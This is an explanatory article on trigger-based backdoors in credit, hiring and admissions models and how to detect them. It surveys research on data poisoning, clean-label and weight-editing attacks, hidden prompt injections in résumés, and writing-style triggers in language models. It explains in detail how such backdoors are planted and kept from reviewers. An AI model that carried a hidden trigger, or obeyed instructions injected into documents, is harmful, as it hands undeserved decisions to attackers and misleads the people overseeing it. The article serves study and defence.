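# Trigger-based backdoors in automated decision-making models and their detection

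## Decision models and how a hidden trigger gets into them

A decision model is a computer program that sorts applicants. Banks use such models to approve or decline loans, employers use them to screen job applications, and some universities use them to rank candidates for admission. A training procedure derives the model's rules from past cases, so nobody writes them by hand. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that stays dormant until a secret pattern, the trigger, appears in an application. The model then returns the decision that the attacker picked in advance (the target label), which for a loan would usually be "approve". On applications without the trigger, it decides much as an honestly trained model would.

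The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier for US street signs that worked normally except that it classified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. Researchers had corrupted the training data of worm detectors and spam filters about a decade earlier, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. Those early attacks degraded the whole model, so anyone monitoring its accuracy would usually notice, whereas the sign classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images.

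*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside supplier, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. The bank tests the finished classifier on data it has held back and finds the promised accuracy. It does not know that Snoogle has built in a mechanism by which a tiny change to any customer's profile, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which digits to change.

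The story is invented, but nothing in it is far-fetched, and the bank's check is a sensible one. It fails because the altered profiles are so rare. If one ordinary application in a million happened to contain the right digits, a test on 5,000 applications would have about one chance in 200 of including even one, and a single odd approval among 5,000 decisions would not move the accuracy figure anyway. (Goldwasser and colleagues go on to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can hide some backdoors from every efficient test.)

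### From past cases to a decision

The textbook chapter *Logistic credit scoring* describes the lender's problem. When a borrower applies for a loan, the bank has information such as the borrower's age, income and employment history, and the loan's size and interest rate, but it does not know whether the borrower will repay. For old loans it knows both, so each one can serve as a training example that pairs a description with a label, "default" or "no default". The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the known labels.

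The trained model returns a score for each new application. In credit, this is typically an estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a fixed period, often twelve months, as Osterrieder (2025) explains in teaching material on credit scoring. The lender then sets a threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent, an applicant with an estimated risk of 8 per cent gets the loan and one with a risk of 12 per cent does not. Hiring and admissions models can work the same way, except that the labels in the past cases may simply be what a recruiter or admissions officer decided at the time.

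Some decision models take records, such as the rows of numbers and categories just described. Others take text, such as a CV, a covering letter or a personal statement. To build a model that takes text, developers usually start with a language model, which has already learned the regularities of written language from a very large body of writing. They can train it further on labelled applications until it works as a classifier, or simply instruct it to read an application and return a rating. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* that organisations increasingly use language models to make decisions. Few good figures exist on how many of those decisions concern applicants. The Bank of England reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) that foundation models, the broad class of large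 general-purpose models that includes modern language models, made up 17 per cent of all AI uses in the sector, but that figure covers everything from customer service to coding.

### The definition

Write $F$ for the finished model, $x$ for an application and $y_t$ for the target label. Write $T$ for the trigger function, which takes an application and returns the same application with the secret pattern added. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, a study of attacks on record-based models, ask two things of a backdoored model:

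$$F(T(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every application } x$$

$$F(x) \approx F_{\text{honest}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ without the trigger}$$

Here $F_{\text{honest}}$ is the model that the same training would have produced without an attacker. The first condition makes the backdoor useful to an attacker, because it covers *any* application, including one from somebody with no income and a history of default. The second condition keeps the backdoor hidden. It compares the backdoored model with an honest model rather than with the truth, so the backdoored model can still make the many mistakes that an honest one makes.

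In the loan story, $T$ needs a secret, so Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains the classifier and produces a key. Activate takes an application and the key and returns a slightly altered application that flips the classifier's decision. The change can differ from customer to customer, so a bank that caught one cleaned profile would not necessarily know what to look for in the next. Simpler attacks have no key, and their trigger is one fixed pattern that works for anyone who learns of it.

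It may seem odd that a model can satisfy both conditions at once. Gu and colleagues offer a picture of why it can. Imagine two networks working side by side, an ordinary classifier and a detector for the trigger, with a final step that overrides the classifier whenever the detector fires. An attacker usually cannot bolt a second network on, because the customer has specified the model's structure. But the attacker can find weights for the specified structure that do both jobs, and ordinary training is enough to find them. If the training set holds $n$ examples and the attacker has altered $m$ of them, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

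$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-m} L(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(F_\theta(T(x_j)),\, y_t)$$

where $L$ is the loss on a single example. The first sum pulls the model towards correct decisions on ordinary applications. The second pulls it towards the target label whenever the trigger is present. Since hardly any ordinary application contains the trigger, the two sums barely compete. And nothing about the procedure is abnormal: as Gu and colleagues point out, picking up on some property of an input and treating such inputs differently is what neural networks are for.

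### Who could plant one

An attacker needs some control over how the model is built and, later, a way to give it an input containing the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. Showing the trigger to a car's camera requires tampering with the physical world, whereas an attacker can present it to a decision model by submitting an application, which anyone may do.

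An attacker with some control over the training data can plant a backdoor by adding or altering examples, which is called *poisoning*. In the standard version, which *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes, the attacker adds the trigger to a fraction of the examples and changes their labels to the target label. The victim then downloads the data set and trains on it in the normal way. A broker who sells historical loan data could do this by putting the pattern on some defaulted loans and marking them as repaid, and so could an employee who can edit the lender's own records. A supplier who cannot change the labels, for instance because the bank fills in the repayment history from its own ledger, would have to use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example keeps a label that looks correct. The supplier would put the pattern only on loans that were repaid, and the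 model would learn to associate it with repayment. *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, assumes a similarly restricted attacker, who can alter a limited number of examples from outside sources and has no influence on the training itself. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more altered examples, but they also consider them the more realistic threat.

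Someone who controls the training code can add a backdoor without changing the stored data. Tajalli and colleagues mention changing the program that loads the data so that it adds the trigger to some of the examples as they enter training. A reviewer who later opened the data file would find nothing wrong with it. The lender's own data scientists could do this, as could any contractor who maintains the training pipeline. Outsiders whom the lender has never dealt with could also do it, because training programs rely on third-party libraries, many of them open source, and Vassilev and colleagues count these among the things an attacker might modify.

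An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights of a finished model. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set weights by hand, and the test cases in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) include language models backdoored by direct weight editing. A vendor could do this before delivery, as could an employee or hosting company with permission to overwrite the model file. The training data and training code would both be clean, so reviewing them would not reveal the backdoor.

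A backdoor can also enter through a pretrained model. Most organisations download a language model and adapt it with their own examples, a step known as fine-tuning, rather than train one from nothing. Whoever published the download, or managed to swap the file, may have planted a backdoor in it. Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the model's structure and the user's intended task but has never seen the user's data, and so practises on substitute data in the hope that the backdoor will survive fine-tuning. The early evidence that it can survive was rather crude. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, and with the trigger present its accuracy fell by 25 per cent on average. A loan fraudster needs one specific answer, which a general loss of accuracy does not supply. Cheng and colleagues review later attacks on language models that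 aim at a chosen label and persist through fine-tuning on clean data.

A supplier that does the whole training job, like Snoogle, has the first three of these kinds of control. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, the customer specifies the model's structure, receives the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed figure. The customer therefore doesn't notice anything the supplier does that keeps the specified structure and reaches that accuracy.

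The bank's trust in a supplier appears to be ordinary behaviour among UK financial firms. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third-party AI accounted for 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated most material, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77 per cent for the ones they had built themselves, and 81 per cent relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. The survey covers AI of every kind, and its largest category is operations and IT, so the figures are not a count of outsourced loan classifiers.

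### Measuring a backdoor

Nearly every experiment on backdoors uses the *poisoning rate*, the share of training examples that an attacker has altered. If a lender trains a model on 10,000 records and an attacker has altered 100 of them, the poisoning rate is 1 per cent. Attackers want a low rate because a few altered records are easier to overlook.

The lender tests the model on fresh records without the trigger, and it decides 84.8 per cent of them correctly. This is the model's *clean accuracy*. A model trained on the unaltered records would have scored 85.0 per cent. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, also judge clean accuracy against an unpoisoned model. The comparison matters because a low score alone does not prove that a model was poisoned. On their loan data, even unpoisoned models scored only 66 or 67 per cent. A researcher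 can train an unpoisoned model for comparison, but a lender who has bought a single finished model has nothing to compare it with.

The last number is the *attack success rate*. If the model rejects 500 applicants but approves 490 of them when the trigger is added to their applications, the rate is 490 out of 500, or 98 per cent.

The 500 have to be applicants whom the model would otherwise have rejected. Suppose the tester had instead used 1,000 applicants, half of whom the model approves anyway. A pattern with no effect would then "succeed" 50 per cent of the time, and a trigger that changed the decision for only 100 of the 500 rejected applicants would score 60 per cent, when its real rate is 20. Published definitions differ on this. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) counts the share of all triggered test inputs that receive the target label, whereas Cheng and colleagues use a "label flip rate"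 that leaves out inputs already belonging to the target class. With ten equally common classes, as in digit recognition, including those inputs raises a useless trigger's score by only ten percentage points. With two outcomes and a lender who approves most people, it can give a useless trigger a very high score.

Even the stricter definition needs some care with decision models. "Belonging to the target class" normally refers to the true label, so in lending the test would use applicants who later defaulted. A model that is right two times in three will already approve a fair number of those by mistake, and the test would wrongly attribute those approvals to the trigger. Using only applications that the model rejected before the trigger was added avoids this problem. Running the same 500 altered applications through an honestly trained model provides a further check, because some alterations,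 such as asking for a smaller loan, make approval more likely even without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues include this comparison in their definition, which requires the backdoored model's answer to differ from the honestly trained model's on the same triggered input. If an honestly trained model approved 40 of the 500 altered applications, the backdoor itself would account for only about 450 of the 490 approvals.

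## How a backdoor differs from gaming, hidden instructions and learned shortcuts

An applicant who gets an undeserved approval has not necessarily used a backdoor. Honest models make mistakes, some applicants know how to provoke them, and some lenders write exceptions into their own software. A backdoor meets four conditions. Someone planted it in the model, it stays dormant on applications without the trigger, it works reliably on applications with the trigger, and it is secret from the people who answer for the decisions. (Secrecy from applicants is not enough. Lenders keep their fraud checks from applicants, and nobody calls those backdoors.)

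A tester can measure dormancy and reliability, the two conditions in the formal definition given earlier. But most of the hard cases depend on facts about people, namely whether someone planted the behavior and kept it secret.

| Case | Planted in the model | Dormant without the pattern | Reliable with it | Secret from the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
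| Adversarial example | No | Yes | Often, but usually for one input | Yes |
| Hidden instruction in a résumé | No | Yes | Depends on the model | The text is, the weakness is not |
| Essay padded for a scorer | No | Mostly not | Depends on the essay | No |
| Accidental reward for a presentation habit | No | Usually not | Rarely | Perhaps nobody knows of it |
| Open override rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

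### Altered inputs and honest models

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that a model trained without tampering makes the wrong decision. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for a weakness it already has, either by reading its weights or by querying it many times. In the classic form, the alteration is too small for a person to notice and works on only one input, so the attacker must search again for each new one.

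In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues distinguish backdoors by two features. A backdoor trigger is a single transformation that works on most inputs, and people may well notice it, as long as it doesn't change their own judgement of the input. A universal adversarial perturbation is closely related, since it is one small change that makes a model misclassify almost any input, but Tao and colleagues point out that it has no particular target label. This difference matters when a model chooses among a thousand image classes, but much less when it chooses between two outcomes, because the only wrong answer for an applicant who deserves rejection is approval.

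The loan story shows that the other difference can disappear too. Snoogle's changes differ from customer to customer, so the bank could easily mistake a cleaned profile for an adversarial example. Unlike an ordinary attacker, Snoogle has a key, so it does not have to search for changes that work. It has the key only because it built the model. The bank could not learn any of this from the altered application.

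### Instructions hidden in résumés

A language model that screens résumés receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's text together, and it may follow an instruction that the applicant has written into the text. This is called *prompt injection*. The applicant can hide the instruction from human readers by writing it in white on a white page, and the software that extracts text from the file will still pass it to the model.

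Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, tested hidden commands in CVs using three invented candidates for a data science job. The weakest had a business degree and had only worked as a supermarket cashier. Two versions of the Qwen 3 model both recommended the best candidate, who had a doctorate, but switched to the cashier when his CV contained a hidden command. The standard version credited him with Python experience that his CV did not mention. The version that reasons step by step gave a more careful justification, that a native German speaker would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. This is a case study of one model family and gives no success rate.

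Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) report rates from an experiment in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, and added one sentence to one résumé. In some runs the sentence only praised the candidate, and in others it was an instruction to treat the candidate as superior to all the rest. They ran each set-up 100 times, with the résumés in random order.

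When all ten candidates had five years of experience, the command raised the résumé containing it by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Praise had a similar effect with DeepSeek (4.2 places) but little effect with GPT-4o-mini, where it improved the candidate's rank in only 7 per cent of runs. In a second pool, five candidates had five years of experience and five had ten. Baxi and colleagues conclude that a weaker candidate can "occasionally" overtake a stronger one in this pool, but that seems to understate their DeepSeek result, in which the command raised a five-year candidate by an average of 6.5 places. If DeepSeek initially ranked the weaker five at the bottom, their average rank was eighth, and a gain of 6.5 places would put a candidate close to first.

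The advantage shrank as more applicants added the same sentence. When DeepSeek ranked equally qualified candidates, it almost vanished once about 80 per cent of them had done so. Applicants in a ranking compete for the same places, so a backdoor in a ranking model would also lose its value if everyone used it. In a loan model that compares each applicant with a fixed threshold, either trick would work just as well however many applicants used it.

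In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, some dating back to 2019, for hidden text meant to manipulate screening. Their program first looked for text that was too small or too faint to see, and a language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 per cent.

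They call that figure a lower bound, but it could be too high as well as too low. Their manual checks suggest that about 14 per cent of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would bring the rate down to about 0.9 per cent. They also inspected 100 résumés that two separate detectors had passed, and found nothing hidden. But a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate of 2 or 3 per cent among the résumés that passed, so the true total could be several times higher.

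More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, presumably to satisfy keyword-matching software. In the longer-running of the two data sets, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell back to 0.67 per cent by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to compare, so they could not tell whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

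A hidden list of false skills gives false information to a model that is working as intended, because the employer wants it to reward those skills. A hidden instruction is more like a backdoor, because it can sit in any résumé and has no effect until the model reads it. But the applicant has not planted anything in the model. The weakness comes from how language models process text, so a replacement trained without tampering would probably have it too. Zhang and colleagues note that online forums and career-advice communities discuss these techniques, so the weakness is also public knowledge.

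Hidden instructions also leave evidence in the document. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a "concealment dilemma". An applicant can reword an instruction to get it past a filter that looks for commands, but hidden text in a résumé is suspicious whatever its wording. If the applicant leaves the text visible, a recruiter may read it. Barach tested a detector on 104 synthetic documents, and it missed only four injected résumés, all of which had visible instructions. (The test used a simple simulated screener, so its figures for successful attacks are not evidence about real models.) A backdoor trigger avoids the dilemma because it doesn't have to be an instruction or be hidden. For example, a planted trigger can be just the writing style of the visible text.

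### Essays written for the scorer

Automatic essay scorers decide grades and sometimes contribute to admissions decisions. Students who learn what a scorer rewards can write to suit it. This is gaming in the ordinary sense, because the student exploits a general fault in the scorer.

*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each word contributed to an essay's automated score. For one scorer, keeping only about 31 per cent of an essay's words still gave a score within one point of the original. Adding a false statement such as "the world is flat" could raise the score.

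In a follow-up, *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) looked for short strings of words that would raise any essay's score when added to it. They tested three scorers on essays by American high-school students. With one scorer, adding three abstract nouns raised the score of every essay on one question, by half of the score range on average. Two human experts who looked at altered essays thought the scores should go down slightly. The study's summary gives the share of essays affected by a few added words as about 95 per cent, but in the detailed results three added words raised the scores of anywhere from 41 to 100 per cent of essays, depending on the question and the scorer. These scorers are several years old, and a current language model may not have the same faults.

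Most of this fails the dormancy condition. A scorer that overweights certain words does so in every essay, including those of students who don't know the trick. But some of the words the search found were very rare in the training essays and had appeared with only a few of the possible grades. The scorer had learned to associate each of these words with those grades, and the association almost never affects a grade because hardly anyone uses the word. These associations arose by chance, but an attacker who uses clean-label poisoning creates the same kind on purpose.

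### Presentation that moves the score

A screening model might learn to prefer résumés in a certain layout without anyone intending it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested how much presentation matters when the qualifications stay the same. They invented 102 candidates across 17 occupations, with set levels of skill and experience, and wrote each candidate's résumé in five ways: a plain bulleted list, a wordier version, a version in paragraphs, one with the polish of AI-written prose, and one with the jumbled text that file conversion can produce. An automatic check removed five of the 510 résumés because the facts had changed.

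Each language model then scored every résumé separately. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates in the plain version, then checked whether the result held when both candidates appeared in another version. Across 1,000 such comparisons, the result changed 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A Llama 3.1 model was best at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones, ordering them correctly 78 per cent of the time, but its result still changed in 29.6 per cent of the comparisons.

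Chen and Xiao describe these changes as reversals, which overstates them a little. Their count includes cases where a tie became a preference or a preference became a tie, and some of the pairs were equally qualified by design. They also rewrote both résumés in a pair in the same way, so the figures do not measure how much an applicant would gain by changing layout when rivals keep theirs. They report no test in which a model scored an identical résumé twice, which matters because repeated scores can be unstable. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted the same résumés repeatedly to eight public AI platforms. Most gave fairly consistent scores, but with one version of Google's Gemini the scores for an underqualified candidate had a standard deviation of almost 30 per cent of their average.

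Untampered models probably do react to presentation, even after a generous allowance for noise. But the reactions Chen and Xiao found are closer to instability than to a consistent reward for one habit of presentation, and they lack the fixed direction of a backdoor, which always pushes towards the target label. They may still help to hide a backdoor, because a recruiter who sees a reformatted résumé go from rejected to accepted has seen something that untampered models often do.

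Some presentation habits are also legitimate evidence. In a study of digital footprints in credit scoring, Berg and colleagues found that how customers typed their details on a website, for example without capital letters, helped predict whether they would pay. A lender may dislike using such a signal, or may not be allowed to, but a model that has picked it up has learned something true about past customers. So if a loan model reacts to capital letters, a reviewer cannot assume that the reaction is a mistake, let alone that somebody planted it. An attacker who builds a trigger out of typing habits can offer an innocent explanation for each of them.

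### An override that everyone knows about

A bank's software might approve any application carrying a code issued by the head of lending. The rule is deliberate, does nothing without the code, and works every time. It differs from a backdoor only because it is written down where the bank's managers and auditors can read it. If a programmer had secretly added the same rule, it would be a backdoor in the older, purely software sense.

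With language models, whether an instruction is a legitimate rule or an attack can depend on who gives it. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, observe that a request to waive a mandatory qualification is an attack when an ordinary recruiter makes it and a valid exception when an authorised administrator does. They sent such requests to four models, which obeyed an unauthorised user 65 per cent of the time when they had no information about who was allowed to ask. Adding rules about permissions reduced this to 6 per cent. With those rules in place and the user's request clearly separated from the rest of the text, three of the four models still obeyed every authorised request.

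An auditor who sees only that a certain code or phrase produces an approval can't tell whether it is a backdoor or an exception the bank permits. The bank's list of permitted exceptions would show which it is, but that list is outside the model.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Each case so far fairly clearly fails at least one condition. The hardest case is a trigger that behaves exactly like a planted one but occurs in a model that nobody has tampered with.

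Tao and colleagues searched for these in 54 ordinary models from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. They used 20 published backdoor attacks as a guide to what a trigger might look like. For each kind, they searched for an alteration within a size limit that would push inputs into a chosen class. They found 315 working triggers, which they call *inherent backdoors*, and at least one in every model. In one widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture sent 94 per cent of 50,000 test images to the target class. A comparable planted trigger covered 4.6 per cent. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative misclassified 90 per cent of the test reviews when one everyday noun was added to them.

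Their definition makes room for such cases. In the notation used earlier, with $H$ for the judgement of a human observer, a model $F$ has a backdoor vulnerability if there is some trigger function $T$ for which three averages are small:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x),\,y)\big] \le \eta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(F(T(x)),\,y_t)\big] \le \tau, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(H(T(x)),\,H(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

The first inequality means that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second that the trigger reliably produces the target label. The third means that a person would judge the input the same way with or without the trigger. The letters on the right stand for small thresholds. None of the three inequalities refers to an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, compares these backdoors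 to flaws in ordinary software, which an attacker can exploit whether a programmer planted them or introduced them by mistake.

The triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. When Tao and colleagues trained three image classifiers on different random selections from one data set, a trigger found in one succeeded on 81 to 96 per cent of inputs in the others. Models trained on similar data apparently pick up similar accidental cues. The study doesn't address whether loan and hiring models contain inherent triggers of this strength. An image has tens of thousands of pixels that a trigger could alter, whereas a loan application may have twenty fields.

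Nobody can infer intent from a model's behaviour, because two models with identical weights will give identical answers to every test, even if one got its weights by accident and the other by sabotage. Programs that search models for planted triggers can therefore also find triggers that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues ran three such programs on their untampered models, and the most productive found 65 working triggers. A lender that got such a result might well accuse its supplier of fraud, but in these cases the accusation would have been false.

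Reliability and secrecy are enough to identify a backdoor in most of the cases in this section, and an investigator with limited time would do well to start with them. Padding is unreliable because it helps some essays much more than others. White text is not secret, since applicants share tips about it in public, and neither is an official override, which appears in the bank's own documents. A pattern that turns 98 per cent of rejections into approvals, and that only one supplier knows about, is both reliable and secret.

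It doesn't deal with inherent triggers, however. Some of them are as reliable as planted ones, and whoever finds one first can keep it secret. A dishonest supplier could train twenty models without poisoning any of them, search each for a convenient trigger, and deliver the model with the best one. The data and code would be clean, and a complete record of the model's training would show nothing wrong. One could say that the supplier planted the trigger by choosing that model, or that it merely found the trigger, but the bank would lose the same amount of money either way.

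The repair depends on whether the trigger was planted or is inherent. If an attacker planted the backdoor by altering the training code, retraining the model on the same data with clean code should remove it. An inherent trigger may well return, because the data that produced it have not changed. To tell which kind it has, the bank could train a clean model on data it trusts and try the trigger on that. A trigger that works on both models is probably inherent. If it works only on the supplier's model, the bank has reason to investigate who built the model, what they changed and who has been submitting applications that contain the trigger.

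## Triggers made of writing style, sentence structure or layout

A style trigger is a secret pattern in how a text is written, and it leaves the facts unchanged. For example, an applicant can describe the same career in a plain covering letter or a very formal one. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, treat style as the habits of word choice and sentence construction that do not depend on meaning. A film review can be favourable or unfavourable in any style, so a classifier can judge reviews without using style, and an attacker can use style as the trigger.

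A style also runs through a whole text, so deleting a few words does not remove it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) exploited this in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*. A program rewrites each sentence separately in the chosen style, so the poisoned examples have almost no words in common. A defence that searches them for a shared phrase may find none. The researchers tested three styles on five kinds of model.

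With applications the separation is less clean, since an admissions committee may be judging the writing too, and untampered models already react to presentation.

### How a classifier learns the link

Suppose a university trains a model on 1,000 past personal statements, half of them from applicants it admitted. Twenty of the admitted applicants wrote in a ceremonious, slightly old-fashioned register, and none of the rejected ones did. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model reduce each statement to two numbers: $q$ for the strength of its content, and $s$, which is 1 if the statement has that register and 0 if it does not. The model's estimate of the probability of admission is

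$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + wq + vs)}}$$

where training has to find $b$, $w$ and $v$. Let $v$ start at zero. With the usual loss for this kind of model, each admitted statement in the register pushes $v$ up in proportion to $1 - p$, the gap between the real outcome and the model's estimate. A rejected statement in the register would push $v$ down, but there are none. Every other statement leaves $v$ alone, because its $s$ is zero. So $v$ can only rise.

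Suppose it has reached 4 when training stops. A weak applicant whose content gives $b + wq = -3$ has an estimated 5 per cent chance of admission. If the same applicant rewrites the statement in the ceremonious register, the total becomes $+1$ and the estimate rises to 73 per cent.

A real language model has to infer $s$ by recognising the register of the text, and some styles are easier to recognise than others. Qi, Chen and colleagues tested this on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification. BERT could tell sentences in the style of the English Bible from ordinary ones 95 per cent of the time, but only 78 per cent of the time for the style of social-media posts. As triggers, the two styles succeeded on 95 and 72 per cent of test sentences respectively. Models that recognise style more accurately may therefore be easier to backdoor in this way.

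### From inserted words to habits of style

Early attacks on text inserted a meaningless rare word or a fixed, unrelated sentence. On BERT, their success rates are at or near 100 per cent when the attacker can change labels, but the triggers are easy to see. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 film-review sentences containing a trigger with 160 ordinary ones and asked three annotators which ones a machine had distorted. The published scores imply that, when the trigger was a rare word, the annotators caught 35 of the 40 and wrongly flagged seven ordinary sentences.

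Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a sentence structure as the trigger instead of an inserted word. Their program paraphrases a sentence so that a subordinate clause comes first, much as "I stayed even though the pay was low" can become "Although the pay was low, I stayed". They chose a structure found in only 0.01 per cent of the training reviews. In a comparison, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with this structure and 89 per cent with the most common one, which appeared in about a third of the reviews.

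The attack altered and relabelled 20 per cent of the training examples. It then succeeded against BERT on 98 per cent of film reviews, 99 per cent of offensive social-media posts and almost every news item. With the poisoning rate raised to 30 per cent, it still succeeded 92 to 99.5 per cent of the time after the victim fine-tuned the model again on clean data. When annotators were tested in the same way as before, they seem to have spotted only about two of the 40 altered sentences. However, a fifth of a training set is a lot of data for anyone except the main supplier to control.

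The attack in *Mind the Style of Text!* uses a program to rewrite text in one of five styles, such as that of Shakespeare or song lyrics. With changed labels and a poisoning rate tuned for each data set, it succeeded on 90 to 98 per cent of film reviews, forum posts and news items across three small language models. Annotators caught four of 40 altered reviews and wrongly flagged nine ordinary ones. The attack lowered clean accuracy on the reviews by about three percentage points, more than inserted words did. It also changed the training process by adding the task of telling poisoned examples from normal ones. Without that step, the success rate on reviews fell only from 95 to 92 per cent, so an attacker who controls only the data would do nearly as well.

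Two years later, You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, replaced the special rewriting program with GPT-3.5 and tried 14 styles, including those of a lawyer and a sports commentator. They used only clean-label poisoning. With 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, the Biblical style succeeded on 92 per cent of film reviews when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, compared with 19 per cent when the older program did.

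The researchers also recruited people to check whether the labels fitted the texts. Workers from an online marketplace barely beat chance, even on the original reviews, so the researchers hired five computer science students instead. The students found fewer wrong labels among GPT-3.5's texts than among those of the older rewriting attacks. A lender that relies on cheap annotators to inspect training data should probably give more weight to the marketplace workers' poor results than to the students' findings.

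When GPT-3.5 rewrote texts without being asked for a particular style, its ordinary prose still worked as a trigger for 40 per cent of film reviews and 96 per cent of news items. The attackers had picked the most useful examples to poison. Many applicants now polish their letters with a language model, and any of them could set off a trigger of this kind.

In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) later reduced the trigger from a complete style to a single attribute, such as short, choppy sentences or a conversational tone. When they poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, an attribute taken from the Biblical style succeeded on more than 99 per cent of test texts in each of three data sets: film reviews, news items and blog posts sorted by the writer's age group.

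Their human test is the most informative of those described here, because the same people judged old and new attacks. Seven students first labelled and rated some altered film reviews to learn what such texts look like. They then saw pages of 20 reviews, half of them altered, and picked out those that seemed odd. The table gives the results, as percentages, with 5 per cent of examples poisoned. "Label fits" is the share of altered reviews whose label agreed with the students' majority verdict. For the original reviews, this share was 93 per cent.

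| Trigger | Attack success rate | Label fits | Missed by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted fixed sentence | 96 | 69 | 22 |
| Fixed sentence structure | 81 | 18 | 38 |
| Biblical style | 99.6 | 87 | 36 |
| Style of social-media posts | 96 | 100 | 54 |
| Plain rewriting, no style requested | 11 | 100 | 94 |
| Attribute: old-fashioned word choice | 99.7 | 93 | 45 |
| Attribute: informal language and slang | 97 | 100 | 64 |
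| Attribute: short, choppy sentences | 99.8 | 100 | 64 |
| Attribute: conversational tone | 83 | 100 | 76 |

These readers caught 62 per cent of the sentences with a fixed structure, whereas the annotators for *Hidden Killer* had caught almost none. The readers had practised, and half of what they saw was altered, so they had good reason to be suspicious. How noticeable a trigger is evidently depends a good deal on who is looking and what they expect. The samples are small, with 20 altered reviews for each trigger.

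Research on attacking a language model's free-form answers is newer. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, tested seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4. In one version of the attack, they did no training and hid the backdoor rule in the instructions that the supplier writes into the model's configuration. On average, the models then put 97 per cent of news articles written in a Biblical style into the attacker's chosen category.

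In another version, they fine-tuned four open models on 500 general requests, a fifth of which they had poisoned. The trigger made the model insert the attacker's sentence into its reply. They then tested the models on customer-support tickets, a task they had not built the backdoor for. The Biblical style triggered the backdoor at least 97 per cent of the time, and the backdoor went off on no more than 2.5 per cent of ordinary tickets. A legal style, which is much closer to what businesses receive, worked 88 to 97.5 per cent of the time, but the backdoor also went off on 11 to 17 per cent of ordinary tickets in three of the models and on 73.5 per cent in the fourth.

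An attacker who uses writing style to trigger a backdoor in a decision model must choose between a rare style and a common one. A style that no honest applicant uses won't trigger the backdoor by accident, but a reader may notice it. Formal business prose won't draw attention, but other applicants also write that way, so the model may approve people who have no connection to the attacker.

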